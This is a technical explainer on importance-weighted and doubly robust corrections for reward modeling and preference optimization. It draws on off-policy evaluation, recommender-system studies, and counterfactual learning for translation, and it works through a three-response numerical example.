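# Importance-weighted and doubly robust corrections for reward modeling and preference optimization

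## Preference pairs, the policy that produced them, and the reweighting identity

Importance weighting and doubly robust estimation are statistical methods for drawing conclusions about one population from data on another. Statisticians developed them for surveys and for medical studies with missing data. In language model training, they address the mismatch that arises when people compare responses generated by one model and developers use those comparisons to train a model that soon generates different ones. Importance weighting gives each comparison more or less weight according to how likely the new model is to generate its responses, relative to the old model. Doubly robust estimation adds a fitted model that predicts the results of comparisons nobody made.

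In reinforcement learning, a *policy* assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a whole response $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly that response. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it.

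### How comparisons train a model

The best-known use of preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes supervised fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

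A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. The summaries came from the model in training at the time, the supervised model it had started from, the Reddit users who wrote the posts, and various baselines. Some newer studies use a finer scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how assistants use what they remember about a person, participants chose among five options from "A much better" to "B much better".

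Labels are noisy. When ten of those participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. It therefore makes sense to treat each label as a random draw. The preference function $g^*(x,y,y')$ is the true probability that $y$ wins against $y'$ for prompt $x$. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) attribute the randomness to which person answers, though the repeated judgments suggest that one person's answers vary too.

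Most methods simplify $g^*$ with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a scalar reward $r^*$ and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

$$g^*(x,y,y')=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give each response an even chance, and a lead of 0.85 gives the better one a 70% chance. Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model $r_\phi$ from a supervised language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. Fitting it means choosing the parameters $\phi$ under which the recorded labels are most probable. With $y^+$ for the preferred response, $y^-$ for the other and $D$ for the dataset, the loss to minimize is

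$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its responses earn high rewards, less a penalty for moving away from a fixed model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

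The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the two models closer together. The usual optimizer is proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Stiennon and colleagues say the KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its responses from straying too far from those used to train the reward model. The second reason matters because a reward model fitted to one model's text may be wrong about another's. The penalty limits the distance between the two models but does not correct the reward model for the distance that remains.

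Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the penalized problem, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy itself:

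$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This loss needs no new text from the model, and the pairs stay fixed throughout training while $\pi$ changes.

### Three policies and one ambiguous name

Three different policies appear in these procedures:

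- The *data-generating policy* $\mu$ is the model, or mixture of models, that produced the responses people compared.
- The *target policy* $\pi$ is the model in training or under evaluation.
- The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fixed model in the KL penalty or the DPO loss.

In the losses above, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stands inside the formula, while $\mu$ hides in the dataset $D$ and determines how often each pair turns up.

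The literature uses "reference policy" for both $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduce $\mu$ as the behavior policy, call it the reference policy in the next sentence, and later use the same name for a separate $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the KL term. Their formulas distinguish the two, as do those in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for both the policy that generated the responses and the anchor of the KL penalty. A reader who sees the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has to check which role the denominator plays, because reweighting data requires the probability under the model that wrote the response, whatever model the penalty uses.

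The ambiguity is harmless in the original DPO recipe, because Rafailov and colleagues sample the pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ itself. They also expected developers to reuse public datasets whose generating model is unavailable. In that case, they recommend fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using the result as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which reduces but does not remove the mismatch. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) does this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, fine-tuning it on the preferred responses in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons before running DPO. It also treats the selection of pairs as a design problem. When developers choose which of several candidate responses to compare, how often a response appears in the data depends on that choice as well as on the model that wrote it.

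The gap is wider in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models. For each prompt in the DPO data for its reasoning model, the developers took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, so the model being trained wrote neither. In the usual statistical set-up, both responses are independent draws from one $\mu$ and a judge then compares them. Here the responses come from two different models, and the label records which model wrote each one.

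### The reweighting identity

Suppose $f(x,y)$ is any quantity of interest, such as a reward or a loss, and the available responses came from $\mu$ although the question concerns $\pi$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y\mid x)$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[f(x,y)]&=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,f(x,y)\\
&=\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(x,y)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}[w(x,y)\,f(x,y)],
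\end{aligned}$$

where $w(x,y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ is the importance weight. A response that $\pi$ writes twice as often as $\mu$ counts double, and one that $\pi$ writes half as often counts half. Putting $f=1$ into the identity shows that the weights average exactly 1 under $\mu$.

A loss on a preference pair depends on two responses, so its pair weight is the product of their importance weights. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this by writing out the probability of a complete record under each policy. In the ratio of these two probabilities, the terms for the prompt and the human label cancel. This assumes that the prompts have the same distribution in both settings and that people judge a given text the same way whichever model wrote it. The weights therefore correct for a shift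 in the responses, but not for a change in users or labelers.

The identity also needs *overlap*. At a minimum, $\mu(y\mid x)$ must be positive wherever $\pi(y\mid x)$ is, because no weight can restore a response that never occurs in the data. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models meet this minimum automatically, since their output softmax gives every token positive probability. However, sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens set those tokens' probabilities to zero. Estimates from a finite dataset benefit from a stronger condition, which is that $\mu$ gives enough probability to everything $\pi$ produces to keep the weights below some moderate bound. Positive probabilities do not guarantee this, and the ratio can become enormous over a long response.

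Older work on evaluating policies from logged data supplies the remaining terms. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a film recommender that records the user's opinion of the film it suggested but not of the others. The *propensity* is the probability that the system would choose the action it took, or in related problems that an item was observed. For text it is $\mu(y\mid x)$, the denominator of the weight. Inverse propensity scoring estimates a new policy's value with importance weights. The *direct method* instead fits a model of the outcome and averages its predictions over the actions the new policy would take. Wang and colleagues note that this is also called *imputation*, because the predictions fill in unrecorded outcomes. Weighting can have high variance when the two policies differ a lot, while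 errors in the fitted model carry over into the direct method's estimate. Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) states that the combined estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are accurate.

### A running example with three responses

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The old model $\mu$ generates them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new model $\pi$ with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. People prefer A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with probability 0.7, and C to A with probability 0.8. A response compared with a copy of itself wins with probability 0.5.

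These preferences are cyclic, so no Bradley–Terry model can fit them. Such a model would have to give A a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. A model that matched the first two probabilities exactly would put the probability that C is preferred to A at about 0.16, but the true probability is 0.8. More data would not help, because the error comes from assuming that each response has a single reward.

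A comparison of whole policies remains possible without rewards. The *total preference* for $\pi$, a quantity that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define, is the probability that a response from $\pi$ wins against a response from $\mu$, averaged over prompts:

$$p^*(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g^*(x,y,y')\big].$$

We compute it here by averaging each response's win probability over opponents drawn from $\mu$. Response C faces A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and another C with probability 0.2, so it wins with probability $0.5\times0.8+0.3\times0.3+0.2\times0.5=0.59$. The same calculation gives $0.5\times0.5+0.3\times0.7+0.2\times0.2=0.50$ for A and $0.5\times0.3+0.3\times0.5+0.2\times0.7=0.44$ for B.

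| Response | $\mu$ | $\pi$ | Weight $w$ | Chance of beating a draw from $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.59 |

Averaging the last column with the probabilities of $\pi$ gives the true total preference, $0.2\times0.50+0.3\times0.44+0.5\times0.59=0.527$. The new model is slightly better than the old one by this measure because it writes C more often. The comparison depends on the opponent because the preferences run in a circle. Against responses from $\pi$, C wins only 50% of the time, and B is the strongest choice at 56%.

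An analyst who has only responses from $\mu$ and ignores the shift would average the last column using $\mu$'s probabilities and get 0.50, the score of any policy against itself. Applying the weights corrects this, since $0.5\times0.4\times0.50+0.3\times1\times0.44+0.2\times2.5\times0.59$ is again 0.527. However, in a sample of ten responses from $\mu$, only about two would be C, and they would carry half of the total weight.

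## Inverse-propensity and doubly robust estimation in recommender systems, and first uses on text

In the running example, weighting gave the right average but put half of the total weight on about a fifth of the observations. Recommender-system researchers found the same problem in tables of film and song ratings, where each row is a user, each column is an item, and most cells are empty. The problem is easier to see in these tables because every possible observation has its own cell.

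The ratings are usually *missing not at random*, meaning the chance that a rating is absent depends on what it would have been. People tend to watch films they expect to like and then rate what they have watched. The recommender adds to the imbalance by showing them items it predicts they will enjoy. A test on the recorded ratings alone therefore contains too few dislikes.

### Weighting the recorded ratings

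Suppose a model predicts every rating in a table of $N$ cells. For user $u$ and item $i$, let $e_{u,i}$ be the error of the prediction, such as its squared distance from the true rating. Let $o_{u,i}$ be 1 if the table contains the true rating and 0 if not, and let $p_{u,i}$ be the propensity, the probability that $o_{u,i}=1$. The developer wants the average error over all $N$ cells but can compute errors only where a rating exists. The inverse-propensity estimate divides each of these errors by an estimated propensity $\hat p_{u,i}$:

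$$\hat E_{\mathrm{IPS}}=\frac1N\sum_{u,i}\frac{o_{u,i}\,e_{u,i}}{\hat p_{u,i}}.$$

A rating with a 5% chance of being observed gets a weight of 20, so it represents itself and 19 similar ratings that were not observed. Since the expected value of $o_{u,i}$ is $p_{u,i}$, correct propensities cancel, and the expected value of the estimate is the true average error. This is the reweighting identity again, with a target distribution that is uniform over all cells.

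Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, first tested the estimate on data where they could check the answer. They took 100,000 film ratings by 944 users, filled in the missing ratings with a model and treated the completed table as the truth. Then they hid about 95% of it. Ratings of 4 and 5 were the most likely to stay visible, and each star below 4 divided that probability by four.

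They compared several deliberately flawed sets of predictions. One set gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true mean absolute errors were 0.102 and 0.026, but estimates from the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look better. The inverse-propensity estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026 over 50 random draws.

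In that test the researchers had set the propensities themselves. Real ratings come without them, so Schnabel and colleagues estimated them for two datasets that also include ratings of randomly chosen items. Yahoo! R3 has more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users picked for themselves, plus a test set in which 5,400 users each rated ten random songs. The estimate came from Bayes' rule:

$$P(o=1\mid \text{rating}=r)=\frac{P(\text{rating}=r\mid o=1)\,P(o=1)}{P(\text{rating}=r)}.$$

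The numerator comes from the recorded ratings. The denominator is the share of each rating among all songs, which can't be estimated from self-selected data, so the researchers set aside 5% of the random test ratings to estimate it. For the other dataset, Coat, they asked 290 online workers to shop for a coat and then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. They estimated the propensities for Coat using logistic regression on attributes of the shopper and the coat. This method needs no random ratings, but it assumes that the attributes account for why people rated some coats and not others.

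Weighting the training loss in this way reduced the mean squared error on randomly chosen items from 1.891 to 0.989 for Yahoo! R3 and from 1.202 to 1.093 for Coat. The weighted method still beat the unweighted one when the researchers made the propensities steadily less accurate in the simulated table. But their error bound grows with the sum of $1/\hat p_{u,i}^2$, so a few very small propensities can dominate it. They suggest that overestimating small propensities may be worthwhile, because the lower variance can outweigh the added bias.

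### Adding imputed errors

Imputation avoids large weights by using a model's prediction of the error, $\hat e_{u,i}$, wherever the rating is missing. Its weakness is that predicting how wrong a rating prediction will be is almost as hard as predicting the rating. The doubly robust estimate starts from the imputed error in every cell and uses the recorded ratings to correct it:

$$\hat E_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_{u,i}\left[\hat e_{u,i}+\frac{o_{u,i}}{\hat p_{u,i}}\big(e_{u,i}-\hat e_{u,i}\big)\right].$$

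The difference $e_{u,i}-\hat e_{u,i}$ is the residual, the part of the error that the imputation model missed. Only the residual carries a weight.

To find the bias, hold $\hat p$ and $\hat e$ fixed and average over which ratings appear. This replaces $o_{u,i}$ with $p_{u,i}$, and subtracting the true error from each cell leaves

$$\mathbb E[\hat E_{\mathrm{DR}}]-\frac1N\sum_{u,i}e_{u,i}=-\frac1N\sum_{u,i}\left(1-\frac{p_{u,i}}{\hat p_{u,i}}\right)\big(e_{u,i}-\hat e_{u,i}\big).$$

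Each cell adds to the bias the relative error of its propensity times the error of its imputation. If at least one of these errors is zero in every cell, the bias is zero, so one accurate model is enough. Suppose a propensity is 0.08 but is estimated as 0.10, a relative error of 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. If the imputation is off by 0.5, that cell adds a bias of 0.1. Plain inverse-propensity weighting sets $\hat e=0$, so if the true error is 2, the cell adds a bias of 0.4.

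Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare three estimators on a table of six cells, two of them with recorded ratings, in *Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random*, the talk that accompanied their paper *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019). The true errors add up to 10. Imputation gives 8, inverse-propensity weighting gives 9.2 and the doubly robust estimate gives 9.92, even though the imputed errors and the propensities it uses are both wrong. These totals come from one draw of the recorded ratings, and other draws would give different totals.

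The paper also uses the estimate to train the rating model, which minimizes the doubly robust estimate of its error. The imputation model is fitted to the errors on recorded ratings, weighted by $1/\hat p$. The two models train together because every change in the predicted ratings makes the imputed errors out of date. The bias formula does not strictly cover this procedure, since it treats $\hat e$ as fixed before the ratings are recorded, and here $\hat e$ depends partly on those ratings.

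The table gives mean squared errors on randomly chosen items for versions of one rating model.

| Training method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ratings without weights | 1.257 | 1.891 |
| Inverse-propensity weights | 1.093 | 0.989 |
| Joint learning without the doubly robust estimate | 1.136 | 1.256 |
| Joint learning with the doubly robust estimate | 0.990 | 0.966 |

On Yahoo! R3, weighting alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On Coat, the doubly robust method adds a further gain about two thirds as large as that from weighting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested on two datasets with self-selected test ratings, one of them from Amazon. On these, joint learning without the doubly robust estimate had slightly lower unweighted error (0.868 against 0.871 on the Amazon data), but the doubly robust method had lower error once they weighted the test errors by propensity.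 A biased test set can therefore hide the benefit of removing bias from training.

### The estimator for policies

In a contextual bandit, a policy sees a context, chooses one action and learns the reward of that action only. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* gives the estimator for a target policy that picks a single action in each context. For a policy that chooses at random, as a language model does, it becomes

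$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\left[\sum_y\pi(y\mid x_t)\,\hat r(x_t,y)+\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x_t)}{\hat\mu(y_t\mid x_t)}\big(r_t-\hat r(x_t,y_t)\big)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the logged reward, $\hat r$ is a fitted reward model and $\hat\mu$ is the estimated data-generating policy. The inner sum is the direct method. With $r(x,y)$ for the true average reward, the bias is again a product:

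$$\mathbb E_x\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\left(1-\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{\hat\mu(y\mid x)}\right)\big(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)\big).$$

In the running example, let the reward of a response be its chance of beating a draw from $\mu$, which is 0.50 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.59 for C. The value of $\pi$ is 0.527. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.50 for all three responses, and the analyst estimates the old model's probabilities as 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With unlimited data, the direct method gives 0.500, inverse-propensity weighting gives 0.479 and the doubly robust estimate gives 0.518. The doubly robust error of 0.009 comes entirely from C. It equals $0.5\times0.2\times0.09$, where 0.5 is the probability of C under $\pi$, 0.2 is the fraction by which C's importance weight is too small, and 0.09 is the reward model's error on C.

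A good reward model also reduces variance. With correct propensities, the variance of inverse-propensity weighting contains a term proportional to $r^2(1-\mu)/\mu$. In the doubly robust estimate, the reward model's squared error replaces $r^2$. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* tests this on nine public classification datasets with between 4 and 26 classes. For each example, the log recorded only whether one randomly chosen class was correct. The doubly robust estimate had a lower root mean squared error than inverse-propensity weighting on seven datasets, tied on one and was slightly worse on another. On the letter recognition dataset, the errors were 0.030 for the doubly robust estimate, 0.049 for weighting and 0.213 for the direct method.

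The gains were larger when the researchers trained classifiers on the estimated losses. On one set of handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 64% with inverse-propensity weighting to 9% with the doubly robust version. The tests all used exact propensities, because the researchers had drawn the classes uniformly themselves. The tests show that the doubly robust version has lower variance, but not how it performs when the propensities are wrong.

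### Two models that are both slightly wrong

Two small errors can multiply into a larger one, because the propensity factor is a relative error and has no upper limit when the estimated propensity is too low. In the running example, suppose the analyst estimates the old model's probabilities as 0.65 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.05 for C. The weight on C rises from 2.5 to 10, and the doubly robust estimate becomes 0.662. Its error is 0.135, five times that of the direct method.

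Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, found the same failure in a simulation. They estimated the average of a quantity that was missing for half of a population, where the true average was 210. They fitted their models to distorted versions of the variables that determined both the outcome and its chance of being missing. The models still looked sound by the usual checks. In one sample, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

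Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each, regression alone had a root mean squared error of 1.72, while the standard doubly robust estimate had an error of 157.21. A few very large weights caused most of that error, but the doubly robust estimate also had a worse median absolute error, at 5.32 against 1.15 for regression. Its root mean squared error grew with sample size, from 12.96 in samples of 200. When either model was correct, the same estimate worked as expected in theory, with errors between 1.17 and 1.75 in the larger samples.

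Kang and Schafer also tried doubly robust estimates that depend less on extreme weights. The best of them sorted people into five groups by estimated propensity and added the groups to the regression, which reduced the error to 2.10. None beat regression alone when both models were wrong. Their example favors regression because the outcome was highly predictable and some estimated propensities were close to zero. In their earlier comparison, where the outcome models explained about half the variance and no fitted propensity was below 0.07, a doubly robust method did slightly better than a purely model-based method. The case for adding weights thus depends on how small the propensities get and how much variance the outcome model leaves unexplained.

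For rating tables, the spread of the doubly robust estimate grows with the imputation error divided by the propensity. This is a problem because the imputation model has the least data for the cells with the lowest propensities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee a tighter bound than for plain weighting only if each imputed error lies between zero and twice the true error. Later work tries to make the method less fragile. *StableDR* (2022) proposes a stabilized form of doubly robust learning for ratings missing not at random. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024) calibrates both the propensities and the imputed errors, adjusting predicted values to agree with observed frequencies, and allows the adjustment to differ across users. The calibrated version performed better in the paper's experiments on real ratings.

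### Translations and parses from deterministic logs

The first applications to whole texts had a more basic difficulty with propensities. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) studies how to improve a translation system using records of its past translations and the feedback on them. To avoid risk, commercial systems show only the translation to which they assign the highest probability. The companion paper *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) adds that learning online, while users wait, would slow the service and prevent developers from testing an update before release.

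A system that always shows its top choice has a propensity of 1 for that translation and 0 for every other. Overlap fails completely, and dividing by 1 corrects nothing. What remains is an average of each logged reward times the new system's probability of the same translation:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n r_t\,\pi(y_t\mid x_t).$$

Maximizing this average does not teach the system to tell good translations from bad ones. If rewards are positive, the average rises whenever any logged translation becomes more probable, including a poor one. Lawrence and colleagues made two changes. They replaced $\pi(y_t\mid x_t)$ with $\bar\pi_t$, which is that probability divided by its average over the log. Making a poor translation more probable now takes weight from the better ones. The system could still do well on this measure by concentrating on the few best-rewarded sentences and neglecting the rest, so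 they also added a reward model that scores translations outside the log:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\left[\big(r_t-c\,\hat r(x_t,y_t)\big)\bar\pi_t+c\sum_y\pi(y\mid x_t)\,\hat r(x_t,y)\right].$$

The constant $c$ controls how much the reward model contributes. It is either 1 or the value that minimizes variance, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$. The formula resembles the doubly robust estimator, but it is accurate only if the reward model is, because there are no correct propensities to compensate for the reward model's errors. The paper calls the objective "doubly controlled" and treats some sampling bias as unavoidable.

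The experiments adapted existing translation systems to new subject matter. The reward was BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference, rather than a human rating, and a small random forest learned to predict BLEU scores. On German-to-English TED talks, the original system scored 22.76 BLEU. Normalizing the probabilities added 0.67 points, including the reward model with $c=1$ raised the gain to 1.41, and choosing $c$ to minimize variance raised it to 2.02. A system tuned directly on human translations reached 25.58. On French-to-English news, the three gains were closer together, at 0.94, 1.05 and 1.13.

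The researchers also logged translations sampled at random from the old system, which gave them real propensities. The best gain on TED talks was then 2.09 points, not significantly better than 2.02. They suggest that the variety of the inputs takes the place of random exploration, since the same word or phrase occurs in many sentences and the system translates it differently depending on the words around it. That explanation fits their linear model, which shares phrase features across sentences. They left neural translation to later work.

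Learning succeeded even though the estimates of translation quality were poor. On 10,000 sampled news translations, self-normalized weighting underestimated a system's BLEU score by 7.78 points, and the doubly robust estimate overestimated it by 6.63. The variance-minimizing constant cut the latter error to 0.95. On TED talks, every method overestimated, and the doubly robust estimate was further off than weighting (7.98 points against 4.00). All of these errors except the 0.95 exceed the largest gain from training, so the estimates could not reliably measure how good a trained system had become.

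Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, moved to a neural network and to feedback from people. A semantic parser turns a question into a formal query that a computer can run. Normalization is hard to use with neural networks because its denominator covers the whole log and changes with every update. The translation experiments had needed batches of at least 10,000 sentences, far more than neural training usually uses, so the researchers devised a reweighting that works with ordinary stochastic gradient training. The related paper *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (2018) describes how the log was made. The old parser produced its most likely query for each of 1,000 questions, and people checked a set of statements about each query. They marked every statement correct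 for 531 of the queries. Lawrence and Riezler report significant improvements from such logged feedback and call their work the first to show them for semantic parsers.

### Conditions in the recommender setting

These estimators are practical on rating tables because a computer can list every item. The Coat dataset has 290 users and 300 coats, or 87,000 cells, so it is easy to add up the imputed error over the whole table. A sentence has too many possible translations for that, so Lawrence and colleagues summed over only the 1,000 candidates that their system ranked highest.

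Developers can also estimate a propensity for each cell from data they have or can collect. The Bayes' rule method needs only one propensity for each of the five possible ratings, and each is estimated from thousands of recorded ratings. The method also needs ratings of items people did not choose, which a developer can collect by asking some users to rate a random selection.

Finally, the weights stay moderate. In the simulated film table, a five-star rating was 64 times as likely to appear as a one-star rating, so the largest weight was 64 times the smallest. Each cell's weight depends on only one probability, whereas the probability of a text is a product over all its tokens.

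## Estimating the probability that the original models gave to each response

Counts and simple regressions, which gave the propensities in the film and song tables, don't work for text because the number of possible responses is enormous and a dataset rarely contains the same one twice. A developer who wants to weight preference data has to compute $\mu(y\mid x)$ from the model that wrote the response, or from a substitute for that model.

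### What a developer needs to know about the data

To calculate a response's probability exactly, a developer needs either the original model or the log-probabilities (logarithms of the token probabilities) saved when the model generated the response. The developer also needs the complete prompt, including any instructions hidden from the user, and the sampling settings. If several models contributed responses, the developer also needs each model's share of the data and the rule for choosing which responses people compared.

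*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a method called RePO, notes that preference datasets often lack explicit information about the policy that generated the responses. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the original supervised model is unavailable, so Xu and colleagues trained their own.

People wrote some of the summaries in the Reddit summarization comparisons, and those summaries have no log-probabilities. A developer would have to estimate the human-written part of the mixture even with perfect records of the models.

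The responses in *Olmo 3*'s preference pairs come from two Qwen3 models that anyone can download, so a developer who knows the sampling settings can compute the probability of every response.

### Scoring responses with a known model

When the original model is available, the developer runs it on the prompt and response and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The sum gives the right denominator only if it is computed under the distribution the response was drawn from, which depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. The reward-model correction of Ackermann and colleagues depends on this sum.

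One such setting is the temperature $T$, which raises every token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. A developer who scores a response sampled this way at a temperature of 1 uses the wrong probability for every token.

Truncated sampling has a similar effect. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a chosen level. Suppose the tokens it keeps have a total probability of 0.95 at each step. The sampler then divides each of their probabilities by 0.95. If the developer leaves out this division, the weight's denominator is too small at every token, and after 100 tokens the weight is about 170 times too large.

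Rescaling the probabilities fixes that error but doesn't restore the discarded tokens. Suppose the target policy gives the discarded tokens a total probability of 1% at each step. The chance that it writes 100 tokens without using any of them is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The other 63% of its responses could never have appeared in the data, so no weighting of the data can represent them. The weights then average 0.37 instead of 1. The loss is smaller if the developer will also truncate the target policy's output, because the target distribution then excludes many of the same responses.

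Models with different tokenizers may split the same word into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token, although the probabilities of the whole text are still comparable. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that spells it, but developers usually score only the standard sequence, which gives a lower bound on the true probability.

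### Data from several models

Companies that update their systems often have logs from several versions. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, compare two ways of weighting such data. The naive method divides by the probability under the particular model that produced each response. The balanced method, known in statistics as the balance heuristic, divides by the probability under the whole mixture. If model $m_k$ wrote a share $\alpha_k$ of the responses, the mixture probability is

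$$\mu(y\mid x)=\sum_k\alpha_k\,m_k(y\mid x).$$

For text, the choice can change a weight by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a 100-token response has probability $10^{-20}$ under model 1 and $10^{-26}$ under model 2. The typical token probabilities are then about 0.63 and 0.55, so the two models need not be very different. With equal shares, the mixture probability is $5\times10^{-21}$, almost all of it from model 1. If the dataset wrongly attributes the response to model 2, the naive denominator is $10^{-26}$, and the weight is 500,000 times larger than the balanced one. The balanced method avoids this error because it uses the models' shares of the dataset rather than the model name attached to each response.

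The balanced method is also better when the model names are correct. Model 2 will write this response about once for every million times that model 1 does. The naive method then gives that one copy a million times the weight of each copy from model 1, although the text is the same. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the balanced estimate never has higher variance than the naive one. The balanced method also needs less overlap, because it requires each response that the target policy can produce to be possible under the mixture, while the naive method requires it to be possible under every model.

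They illustrate the difference with an example that has two inputs and two possible outputs. For each input, the correct output earns a reward of 10 and the other earns 1. The target policy chooses correctly with probability 0.8, the first logging policy with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.2. With one observation from each logging policy, the variance is 64.27 for the naive estimate and 12.43 for the balanced one. Discarding the observation from the second logging policy, which matches the target less closely, lowers the variance to 4.27. A third method keeps the naive weights but multiplies the two observations by about 0.98 and 0.02, which gives a variance of 4.19.

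Those last multipliers are the best possible, but computing them exactly requires the reward of every output, so developers have to estimate them from the log. In tests on three classification datasets, the third method worked better than the balanced one when the logging policies differed greatly, and worse when they were similar. For preference data, this suggests that responses from a model very unlike the target may be worth discarding, even when their probabilities are known.

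The mixture also limits how large a weight can become. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so $\mu(y\mid x)\ge\alpha_m\,m(y\mid x)$ for any component $m$. Therefore

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le\frac{1}{\alpha_m}\cdot\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{m(y\mid x)}.$$

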